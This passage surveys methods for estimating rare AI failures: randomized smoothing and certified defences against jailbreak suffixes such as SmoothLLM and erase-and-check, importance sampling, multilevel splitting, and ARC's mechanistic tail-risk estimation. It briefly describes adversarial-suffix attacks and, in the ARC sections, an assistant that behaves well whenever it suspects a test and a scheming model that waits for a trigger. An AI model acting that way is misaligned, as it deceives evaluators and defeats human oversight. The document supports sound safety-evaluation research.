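Gaussian smoothing can apply directly to the numerical data that some language models take as part of their input. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to features of network traffic before a language model decides whether they indicate an attack. In its tests, robustness against attempted evasion was up to 30 percentage points higher than the certified accuracy. This gap is only weak evidence of how conservative the certificate is, because the evasions were designed against a different model and the two percentages have different denominators.

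Words need another kind of noise. The proof carries over because it only requires sorting points by density ratio to find the worst region. Suppose the 64-bit model is a classifier, and its smoothed version flips each input bit with probability 0.3. If at least 97.2% of the noisy copies of an input get the same class, flipping any five bits of that input cannot change the smoothed answer. However, the base classifier has to give useful answers with about 19 of its 64 input bits flipped.

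A convenient form of noise for text deletes each character with a fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 0.9 and an attacker inserts k characters. With probability 0.9^k, the noise deletes all of them, and what remains looks exactly like a noisy copy of the original text. Class A therefore keeps a vote share of at least 0.9^k × p_A. If p_A is 0.99, this stays above one half for up to six inserted characters. In 2023, Huang and colleagues certified malware detectors with a random-deletion method called RS-Del. With this much deletion, however, the classifier has to recognise the class from about a tenth of the text, which is much harder for a subtle request than for a topic that many words reveal.

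Chatbots raise a further problem because they return free text, and two replies are rarely identical. SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a share of the characters in each, and collects the replies. A judge decides which replies are harmful, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority. SmoothLLM is designed to stop attacks that add a string of seemingly meaningless characters to a harmful request. These strings tend to stop working after a few of their characters change.

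The guarantee depends on that fragility, because it assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change. This assumption lets one calculate the chance that a noisy copy disables the attack. If the chance is 80% per copy, the majority of eleven copies is harmless with a probability of 98.8%. Unlike the theorem for pictures, which holds for every change of a given length, this guarantee does not cover attacks that persuade the model in ordinary sentences, since these remain readable with a few typing errors. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by letting the attack survive k changes with a small probability, but that probability still has to be estimated from experiments on known attacks.

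Erase-and-check, by Kumar and colleagues (2023), uses a filter that classifies prompts as harmful or harmless, and makes no assumption about how fragile an attack is. To guard against an attack string of up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt, it checks the full prompt and the 20 versions that remain after erasing the last token, the last two, and so on. It rejects the prompt if the filter classifies any version as harmful. One of these versions is the original request without the attack string, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the prompt is rejected whichever such string is added. This guarantee is certain when the filter is deterministic.

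The guarantee still depends on the filter recognising the plain request, and it does not cover rewording. Extra checks also give the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt. If it flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, running 21 checks per prompt would lead it to reject 19% of harmless prompts. Errors on similar texts are probably correlated, so the real figure should be lower. The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. For a 100-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens, the filter has to check 166,751 versions.

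## Importance sampling and splitting for rare failures

Smoothing with a fixed number of noisy copies can certify only a limited radius, because even complete agreement among the copies cannot show that disagreement is extremely rare. The same problem arises when estimating a tiny failure probability p. Importance sampling and splitting both make failures occur more often in the sample, then correct for this when estimating p.

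### The cost of plain sampling

If n runs produce k failures, the plain estimate of p is k/n. Its relative error, meaning its standard deviation divided by p, is

√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np),

or one over the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, which means 10^8 runs for p = 10^-6 and 10^11 for p = 10^-9. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule, 10^(r+2) runs for a probability near 10^-r. (Staying within 10% at 95% confidence takes about four times as many, hence the 380 million runs mentioned earlier.)

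The zero-failure test needs only 3 million runs for a tolerance of 10^-6, but it usually gives the same result whether the failure probability p is 10^-8 or 10^-15. A model that runs a billion times a day fails about ten times a day at 10^-8 and about once in 2,700 years at 10^-15.

### Drawing inputs where failures are common

Importance sampling draws inputs from another distribution q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change. Let 1_F(x) be 1 if x lies in the failure set F and 0 otherwise. Then

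p = Σ 1_F(x)·D(x) = Σ 1_F(x)·(D(x)/q(x))·q(x),

where both sums run over all inputs. The second sum is the average of 1_F(x)·D(x)/q(x) when x comes from q. So the tester draws n inputs from q, adds up the weights D(x)/q(x) of the ones that fail, and divides by n. The weight is one over the density ratio, so failures that q makes more common count for less.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over the tester's possible draws is exactly p for any n. This requires only that q give nonzero probability to every failing input that D can produce.

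Suppose the 64-bit model fails exactly when its first 20 bits are all 1, so that p = 2^-20, or about 9.5 × 10^-7. A tester who suspects this sets each of those bits to 1 with probability 0.9 and draws the other 44 as before. About 12% of the draws now fail, each with a weight of 7.8 × 10^-6, so about 720 runs give a relative error of 10%.

A badly chosen q can be much worse than plain sampling. If the tester favours 1s in all 64 bits, failures stay just as common, but their weights vary so much that reaching the same precision takes about 3 × 10^22 runs. That is over a thousand times the number of possible inputs. This kind of mistake is easy to make when inputs have many dimensions.

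The ideal proposal distribution is q*(x) = 1_F(x)·D(x)/p, the reference distribution restricted to the failure set. Every draw from q* is a failure with weight exactly p, so a single draw gives the right answer. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) point out in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* that q* is unusable in practice because its formula contains p, the number the tester is trying to estimate. Drawing from q* also requires knowing where the failures are.

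The cross-entropy method approximates q* in rounds. It starts with a distribution with adjustable parameters, such as a Gaussian with a variable mean. Each round draws inputs, picks the ones closest to failure and fits the parameters to them, weighting each input to correct for how it was drawn. Once failures are common in the samples, a final sample gives the estimate of the failure probability.

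### Reaching failures in stages

Splitting needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input comes to failure, with s(x) ≥ 0 meaning that it fails. For an image classifier, the score can be the highest output for a wrong label minus the output for the right one. Choose rising levels L1 < L2 < … < LK = 0. An input that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so

p = P(s ≥ L1) × P(s ≥ L2 | s ≥ L1) × … × P(s ≥ LK | s ≥ L(K−1)).

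Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample even when p is tiny. Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs from the reference distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share of the inputs, say the top tenth, reaches it. If that level would be above 0, use 0 instead.
3. Record the share that reaches the level, and discard the other inputs.
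4. Copy randomly chosen survivors until there are N inputs again.
5. Move each copy by many small random changes, rejecting any change that takes it below the level. For a uniform reference distribution this is enough to make the copies spread out over the inputs above the level in the right proportions. Other distributions need an extra acceptance rule.
6. Return to step 2 until the level is 0, then multiply the recorded shares.

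Splitting can express a failure probability of 10^-9 as a product of nine factors of 0.1. With 1,000 inputs per level, the estimate of each factor has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The nine squared errors add up to about 0.081, so the relative error of the product is about 28%. Plain sampling would need about 1.2 × 10^10 runs for the same precision.

The 28% assumes that the inputs at each level are independent, which is roughly true only if the copies move far enough from their originals. Each move also requires another run to score the new input. With 1,000 moves per copy, the eight rounds of moves take 8 million runs, about 1,500 times fewer than plain sampling. If the failure were ten times rarer, splitting would need one more level, while plain sampling would need ten times as many runs.

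### Splitting on neural networks

Splitting dates from a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on how particles pass through matter. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied the adaptive version to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They had to add a stopping rule because, if p is zero, the levels keep moving towards failure without ever reaching it. Their version stops and returns zero once the running product falls below a chosen minimum.

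The first test used a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled 500 of its properties and found counterexamples to 172. Splitting, with 10,000 inputs per level and 1,000 moves per copy, found a counterexample for all 172 and estimated a failure probability of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10^10 runs missed the 8 rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

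No verifier could give the correct answers for larger networks, so Webb and colleagues checked splitting against plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to find. The two methods agreed on the largest network, an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while plain sampling took about an hour. Networks with more inputs needed more moves per copy to reach the same accuracy.

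They also tracked a digit classifier during training meant to protect it against pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Failures under changes of up to 0.3 became more common again after about 20 rounds of this training. The minimum in this experiment was e^-250, or about 10^-109. Plain sampling can't check a probability that small, so confidence in it rests on how well the method did at much larger probabilities.

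More recent work extends both methods to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activations, and *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to a model's replies.

### Rare crashes in simulated traffic

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used the cross-entropy method to test complete driving systems. The simulator puts the tested car on a 2-kilometre stretch of a Californian highway with five other vehicles, driven by a neural network trained on recordings of real traffic. The reference distribution covers the starting positions and speeds and 404 of the network's weights. A run counts as dangerous if the time to collision ever falls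 below a threshold.

The method learned to box in the tested car and speed up the vehicles behind it by 20%. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors, for a driving system that uses camera images. Each column is based on 50,000 runs.

| Threshold | Cross-entropy method | Plain sampling |
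|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The cross-entropy estimates are more precise in the first three rows, but lower in all four. At a threshold of 0.24, the gap is about 2.5 standard errors. The rows share the same runs, so they are not independent evidence, and chance may explain the gap. But the gap could also arise if the learned distribution missed some kinds of dangerous traffic. A second driving system, without a camera, shows a similar gap at one threshold, with an estimate of 108 ± 10 per 100,000 compared with 133 ± 3 from 1.3 million plain runs.

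The comparison also leaves out the runs used to learn q. For the second system, learning q took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, and the estimate took another 100,000. At the rarest threshold the result was 20 ± 9 per million. Plain sampling with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 5 per million. For the camera-based system, O'Kelly and colleagues learned q from only 20,000 runs, and even counting those, the method does better than plain sampling for the rarest events.

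### Failure regions that no sample reaches

Suppose the 64-bit model also fails when its first 20 bits are all 0. This doubles p to 1.9 × 10^-6, but the tester who favours 1s will draw such an input only once in 10^20 runs on average. After 720 runs the estimate is still about 9.5 × 10^-7, half the true value, and the observed relative error is still about 10%. The estimate remains unbiased because such a draw would have a weight of 95 trillion, which would offset the underestimates from runs without one, but nobody will run the test often enough to expect one.

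*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai et al., 2021) proved that the same thing happens with Gaussian inputs. Suppose a system fails if a standard Gaussian variable is above γ or below −kγ, and the tester draws from a Gaussian centred on γ. The estimate then settles on the probability of the upper region alone, with a small observed error. For γ = 5 and k = 0.9, the lower region is more likely, and the estimate is about one-thirteenth of the true failure probability.

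In their experiments, a cross-entropy method with a single Gaussian found only one of a problem's two dominating points, the locally most likely failures that q would normally have to cover. Its estimate of the failure probability was about 50% too low, even though its observed relative error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy method with two Gaussians did well, but the tester would have had to know that two were needed.

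Splitting can miss a region even when every move works as intended. Suppose half of all failures lie at the end of a narrow route that contains only one in 10,000 of the inputs at the first level. With 1,000 inputs per run, about 90% of runs have none on that route and return half the true failure probability. Most of the others have one, which represents ten times the route's proper share, so they return about five and a half times the true value on average. If a tester repeats the run ten times, gets one high result and discards it as an outlier, the remaining runs give half the true value and no evidence of the missing failures.

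*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) simulates a system with two channels leading to the rare event. With one choice of score, very few runs used the upper channel, but those few gave much larger estimates and contributed a lot to the average. With another score, about half of the runs used each channel. Repeating the test with different scores is therefore a useful check, although two scores can miss the same region.

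Much recent work tries to make such misses less likely:

- *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) draws from distributions with heavier tails, which produce distant inputs more often. On a problem with three failure regions, an established method with light tails overlooked the third.
- *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines importance sampling with the rising levels of splitting.
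- Kinnear and DiazDelaO borrow from evolutionary algorithms, which keep separate groups of samples near separate peaks of the score. Their method consistently avoided the breakdowns of earlier ones on several test problems with multiple failure regions.
- *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) builds q from several normalizing flows, which are neural networks that turn simple noise into a more complicated distribution whose probabilities one can still calculate.

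Most of these methods come from structural and mechanical engineering, where a system may have only a few failure regions, but neural networks can have far more. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) reports a huge number of dominating points for a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons. It argues that the estimate can still be accurate without the less significant points, but a tester can safely omit them only after finding the significant ones.

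### From an estimate to an upper bound

A tester who wants to establish p ≤ ε needs an upper bound on p. An unbiased estimate doesn't provide one, because unbiasedness doesn't limit how often the estimate falls far below p. Markov's inequality does give a lower bound, as in CountingProVe. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a lower bound on p with 95% confidence.

Drawing half of the inputs from D itself can give an upper bound without assumptions. No weight can then exceed 2, so failures are at least half as common in the test as under D. Supporting a tolerance of 10^-6 then takes six million failure-free draws, twice as many as plain sampling needs. The other half of the draws may find failures sooner, but they don't reduce the number of failure-free draws the guarantee requires.

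Without assumptions, no method that only runs the model can do much better than plain sampling. Suppose the failing inputs are a random millionth of all inputs, and the model's outputs elsewhere give no hint of them. Each new input fails with a probability of about 10^-6, no matter how the tester chooses it, so finding one failure with 95% probability takes about 3 million runs. Importance sampling and splitting save runs only because failures usually follow a pattern.

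Arief and colleagues get an upper bound on p by assuming orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if an input fails, every input at least as extreme in each coordinate also fails. It follows that if an input is safe, every input no more extreme in any coordinate is also safe, so each safe input rules out a box of inputs. The inputs outside these boxes form an outer set that contains all the failures, so its probability is at least p.

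One method trains a small ReLU network to describe a set that contains the failure set but is slightly larger and has a smoother edge. Because this network is fully known, an optimisation program can find all the dominating points of the larger set, and importance sampling can cover every one. This gives an upper bound on the failure probability p, up to a small sampling error. If the network describes the failure set badly, the bound becomes looser but remains valid. In a test on random walks, the bound was at most 2.5 times the true probability.

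They also applied the method to a simulated car that follows a human driver, where the random inputs are 15 changes in the driver's throttle. Checking whether the crash probability was below 10^-8 took 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, while plain sampling would have taken an estimated 3.7 months. To support the monotonicity assumption, they plotted random inputs two coordinates at a time. The plots showed no exceptions, but they do not prove the assumption. Harder braking by the car in front plausibly makes a crash more likely, but for an image classifier there is usually no reason to expect that making every pixel change larger preserves a failure.

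## Estimating rare failures from a network's internals

Importance sampling and splitting reduce the number of runs needed only if the search eventually reaches failing inputs. A tester with the network's weights can also study how the network computes its answers, and may be able to estimate the probability of a failure without producing one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argued for this approach in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), using the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest anything that causes large-scale harm. Developers normally search for inputs that lead to such suggestions and train the assistant on them. That fails if the inputs are too rare to find, or if the assistant deliberately behaves well whenever it suspects a test. ARC argues that even a deceptive assistant would occasionally mistake a test for real use. Its probability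 of failing in testing would be tiny but still far higher than a harmless assistant's, so a good enough estimate could distinguish the two.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the structure of the network rather than from observed failures.

### A failure that nobody can find

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, consider a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular output, but we can easily estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random, which gives 2^-256, or about 10^-77.

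Suppose the 64-bit model fails when the first 40 bits of its input's SHA-256 hash are all 0. If the hash behaves like a random function, about 2^24 inputs fail, give or take 2^12. The failure probability p is therefore 2^-40, or 9.1 × 10^-13, to within about 0.02%. A tester can work this out without running the model. Plain sampling would need about a trillion runs to find one failure and 2^64 runs, as many as there are inputs, to match the precision. However, the estimate depends on the unproven assumption that SHA-256 behaves like a random function. That assumption is well tested for SHA-256, but a similar one would be much less certain for a trained network.

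### Rare tokens from small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several estimation methods on transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and computer code. A "failure" in these experiments is a harmless event in which the model's top choice for the next token is a particular target token. The models always pick the top choice, so all the randomness is in the input.

The experiments used eight input distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code, English words, Spanish words and capital letters after "He screamed:". Inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long. The token at each position is sampled independently, so the English inputs are strings of common words without grammar.

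To learn the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and limited each method to 2^16 runs (65,536). A set of 65,536 plain samples would include a token of probability 10^-5 about half the time, but a token of probability 10^-9 only about once in 15,000 such sets.

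Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. Both use the target token's logit, which is the score the model gives that token before picking the highest-scoring one.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the token probabilities at each position separately:

q_i(x) ∝ D_i(x)·exp(s_i(x)/T).

Here D_i(x) is the probability of token x at position i under the reference distribution, and s_i(x) estimates how much placing x at that position raises the target's logit. The temperature T controls how far q moves from the reference distribution. The estimates s_i come from gradients, which depend on the other tokens in the input, so the method alternates between drawing inputs from q and updating s_i.

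ITGIS misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can capture these because it weights whole inputs:

q(x) ∝ D(x)·exp(M(x)/T),

where M(x) is the target's logit on input x. It is impractical to draw from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through the inputs. Each step proposes a replacement for one token, favouring those that the gradient recommends, and an acceptance rule makes the walk visit inputs in the right proportions. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for strings that make chatbots comply with harmful requests.

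### Recombining activations

The third method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), works with the activation vector, the 512 numbers that the network's last step uses to compute the logits. QLD doesn't need to find an input that produces the target.

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activation vectors.
2. Shift and rescale the vectors so that every direction has mean 0 and variance 1 and different directions are uncorrelated.
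3. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that would make the model output the target, and take its direction.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial vectors, and report the share that would produce the target.

Pairing every a with every b from 65,536 recorded vectors gives 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the target requires an unusual a and an unusual b, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. The sample then contains about six or seven of each but probably no input with both. QLD still finds about 43 combinations that produce the target and estimates p at 10^-8.

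The estimate is right only if a and b are independent, but step 2 merely makes them uncorrelated. If one in a hundred inputs with an unusual a also has an unusual b, the true probability is 10^-6, a hundred times the estimate. The sample would most likely contain no input that reveals the problem.

Both importance-sampling methods did better than QLD on average. QLD did better than a baseline that fits a Gaussian to the target logit's lead over the others, and that baseline was barely better than always giving the same estimate. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

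Wu and Hilton still consider methods like QLD promising. Importance sampling has to find failures, so training a model to lower the resulting estimates amounts to ordinary adversarial training. A method that needs no failing input could provide a new training signal. They also acknowledge that their setting is narrow. Real prompts don't consist of independent tokens, and a developer worried about one specific token could filter it out. The behaviours that matter involve long outputs or a series of actions.

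### How to score an estimate of zero

Comparing such methods requires a penalty for wrong estimates. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate p̂ is

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so errors on very rare tokens count as much as errors on more common ones. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Because several methods often return zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens, which someone auditing a real model doesn't have.

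Parulekar and Liu replace this with a loss that stays finite at zero:

∫ (t − p)·(t + c)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

The small constant c keeps the penalty finite, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With c = 0 and α = 2, this is the Itakura–Saito loss, while α = 1.5 treats the two kinds of error alike. The loss is also multiplied by p^(α−2) so that it depends mainly on the ratio of the estimate to the truth.

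The table shows what an estimate costs for a token with p = 10^-9, using the values of c from their main comparison.

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| Zero | 30 | 3,000 |

For a token with p = 10^-5, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 3,400 at α = 1.5 and 30 million at α = 2. The loss is finite, but a few estimates of zero can still dominate a method's average. Parulekar and Liu report that varying c over four orders of magnitude did not change the methods' ranking.

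### Splitting among activations

Their estimation method, GA-AMLS, applies splitting to activation vectors instead of inputs. A vector's score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit once the score reaches zero. Otherwise the method works like ordinary splitting, except that it never has to turn a vector back into text, and each move requires running only the last step of the network.

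Splitting requires a reference distribution in which to move the copies. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a language model's activations, so Parulekar and Liu fit one to recorded activations. They rescale the vectors as in QLD and give each resulting coordinate an independent Student-t distribution, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian does. In tuning runs, Gaussian versions typically had about five times the loss of Student-t versions.

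They tested GA-AMLS on the same models and distributions as Wu and Hilton. With α = 1.5, it did better than all earlier methods on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and about as well as QLD on the 2-layer model. With α = 2, QLD did better than GA-AMLS. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and α = 2 penalises overestimates lightly. The importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens.

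Parulekar and Liu conclude that a cautious auditor checking for catastrophic failures may prefer QLD because it tends to overestimate. But this tendency was observed on these small models and may not hold for others. An auditor who wants a margin of safety could also multiply a less biased estimate by a fixed factor. The factor would have to be large, because the standard deviation of the errors across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the method and setting.

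The measurements of the true probabilities are uncertain too. A token with p = 10^-9 appears only about four times in 2^32 runs, so its measured probability has a relative error of 48%. This error is much smaller than the spread of the estimates, but it makes comparisons for the rarest tokens less reliable.

GA-AMLS can also count activation vectors that no input would produce. And because its coordinates are independent, it can miss ways that extreme values occur together, which is a version of QLD's problem. Parulekar and Liu describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

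### Following a distribution through the layers

QLD and GA-AMLS run the model on random inputs to collect activations. Cumulant propagation starts from a formula for the input distribution and calculates an approximate description of the activations layer by layer, without running the model on any inputs.

The description consists of cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the distribution of activations differs from a Gaussian.

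Each layer first multiplies the activations by a weight matrix. The cumulants of a weighted sum can be computed exactly from those of its terms, so this step adds no new error. The layer then applies an activation function, such as a ReLU, to each neuron. For example, if a neuron's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the ReLU's output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The general formula approximates the activation function with a series of polynomials and adds up the contributions of the incoming cumulants.

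The output of a ReLU is far from Gaussian because it is never negative. But each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and a sum of many weakly related terms is close to Gaussian. A few low-order cumulants are therefore enough to approximate the sum's distribution if the network is wide and its weights are random.

Higher orders matter most for rare events. A Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. For a variable with the same mean and variance but a third cumulant of 0.1, a barely visible asymmetry, the probability is about 0.19%.

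Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC developed this method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of neural network, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). The lead author, Wilson Wu, is not the Gabriel Wu who led the work on language models. The networks have random Gaussian weights and receive Gaussian inputs, and the method estimates the mean output of one particular network from its weights.

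Let n be the width, the number of neurons per layer. Sampling reaches a mean squared error of r² after about 1/r² runs, each taking on the order of n² operations. Wu and colleagues proved that their fastest version needs on the order of n/r² operations in total, a factor of n fewer than sampling. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and an r no larger than the order of 1/n. The error is an average over random weights.

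In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were around 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when the networks had 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times more efficient when they had 4. With 8 hidden layers, they became less efficient than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, its summary of the paper, ARC says that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

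To study rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean output is a probability. They compared their method with sampling that used a similar amount of compute, enough for 5,695 runs. For probabilities around 1.8 × 10^-6, about a hundred times too small to estimate with that many runs, the method's relative error was below 30%. It was more accurate than every alternative for probabilities down to almost 2 × 10^-8. Each error is an average over a group of random networks with similar probabilities, so an individual network's error could be larger.

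### No error bound for a trained network

None of these methods has a proved error bound for a given trained network. ITGIS is unbiased before any adjustment, but that yields only a lower bound on p. QLD assumes independence, and GA-AMLS depends on a fitted distribution. The cumulant propagation theorem covers the average over random weights, and trained weights are not random. An estimate of 10^-9 from any of these methods therefore does not establish the relaxed claim for any tolerance. By contrast, 5,695 failure-free runs establish, with 95% confidence, that p is at most about 5.3 × 10^-4, whether the network is random or trained.

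ARC describes random networks as the base case of an argument by induction, because every network starts training with random weights. The argument still lacks a way to update the estimate as training changes those weights. In a trained network, a few specific high-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track.

ARC had also identified a more basic problem with describing one layer at a time. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x), and the second computes h(x) again and checks that the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that can't determine how h(x) depends on x has to treat the two answers as independent coin flips, so it estimates a 50% probability of agreement. To get the right probability, it would have to detect that both layers perform the same computation.

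### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that understanding how a network works should never be less useful than sampling. *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates this with a detector that flags an output only if three conditions hold. If each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, the probability of a flag is 10^-18. Sampling would take about 10^18 runs to produce one flag, while ARC estimates that measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

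Three million runs, a million for each condition, would give only a rough answer, because a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a given condition. Checking all three conditions in each of 100 million runs gives the product a relative error of about 17%. Sampling needs ten billion times as many runs to find a single failure.

The matching sampling principle makes the conjecture more precise. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network's structure. The explanation must not be much longer than the weights. For any n, the estimator must take no more time than about n runs of the network, and its squared error must be no larger than the expected squared error of sampling with n runs.

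In this form, an explanation could meet the requirement just by stating the answer. ARC therefore adds a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts, because a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them. In another version, an algorithm has to find the explanation during training, using no more than a fixed multiple of the training time.

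The estimator also has to be mechanistic, a term for which ARC has no formal definition. It mainly means that the estimator may never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. If the 64-bit model fails on all of 100 random inputs, sampling suggests that p is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator whose explanation gave no reason to expect failures would count only those 100 inputs and return 100/2^64, or about 5 × 10^-18. The sampling estimate is better in this case, so the principle can hold only if every such pattern has a good explanation.

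Matching sampling is also a low standard for rare failures. When p is below 1/n, an estimate of zero has a smaller expected squared error than sampling with n runs. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because these have more structure to exploit, but there is no proof of this.

### Hard problems and hidden structure

Accurately estimating a tiny p is at least NP-hard in the worst case, as is counting failing inputs. ARC accepts this but responds that the estimates only have to be good enough to detect a model that would deliberately cause a catastrophe.

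Suppose a model fails when its 64 input bits satisfy a formula of 300 random clauses with three variables each. A random input satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the failure probability p, averaged over all such formulas, is (7/8)^300, or about 4 × 10^-18. This is an average of about 74 failing inputs per formula. Most of these formulas have no satisfying assignment, and the average comes from a minority that have very many. But it can be very hard to tell which kind a given formula is, and ARC considers the average a reasonable estimate if the formula was random.

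If training had instead selected a formula with many satisfying assignments, the average would be badly wrong. ARC argues that the training process must then have had access to the information that made the selection possible. An explanation built alongside training could use the same information. ARC therefore holds that an estimate needs to reflect only what the model or its training process "knows".

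The finished weights may not be enough to estimate rare failures. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that studying its code reveals nothing useful beyond what running it reveals. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, concludes that the estimator has to follow the training process to be safe against such scrambling. If so, an outside auditor with only the finished weights could not use the method.

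### Correlations in the world

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at ARC, criticises the programme in *Low Probability Estimation*. One of his examples is a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, assuming independence gives a probability of 8 × 10^-12 that a prompt has all three. But people who write unkind prompts may also be more likely to write untrue ones. If one untrue prompt in a hundred also has the other two properties, the true probability is 2 × 10^-6, 250,000 times higher. This correlation comes from the people who write prompts, and the network's weights may not reflect it.

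ARC answered at the time that the explanation should capture the correlation if the model has learned it, and that otherwise the estimate needn't include it. Matolcsi considers this reasonable for a model that plans to misbehave. But a model usually hasn't learned how often users will accidentally trigger some odd behaviour, so this standard makes the estimates much less useful for ordinary failures.

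Matolcsi also doubts that the standard has a clear meaning. One reading is that the weights contain implicit probabilities shaped by training, but he writes that he never managed to understand what this would mean. The other is that a scheming model has its own estimate of how likely its signal to act is to appear. Extracting that estimate would be valuable, but he sees this as the familiar problem of getting a model to reveal what it believes. The model would have this belief when it makes its plan, so he doesn't see how calculating distributions of activations over many inputs would help find it.

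ARC later gave a different answer about real-world data. A tester can learn the input distribution from samples, because nothing has shaped real-world prompts to fool the tester. The tester can then reserve mechanistic methods for the model, which training may have shaped to look safe. This division is sensible, but rare correlations are still hard to measure. Seeing a combination that occurs in one prompt out of 500,000 takes millions of prompts, and ARC has done little work on this part of the problem.

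### Evidence so far

Matolcsi's main worry is that the estimates may not work at all. When he wrote, ARC's results consisted of a theorem in a toy setting and a method that did worse than importance sampling. He contrasts these with the problem of estimating how often ChatGPT, given ten random English words, would write at least 100 words and end with a threat to kill the user. He thinks a reliable estimate is impossible because so many unlikely stories could end that way.

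The later results on random networks are a partial answer to him, since they show that a mechanistic method can clearly beat sampling on rare events. They provide little evidence about his ChatGPT question, which involves a trained model, a long output and randomness in the choice of every word.

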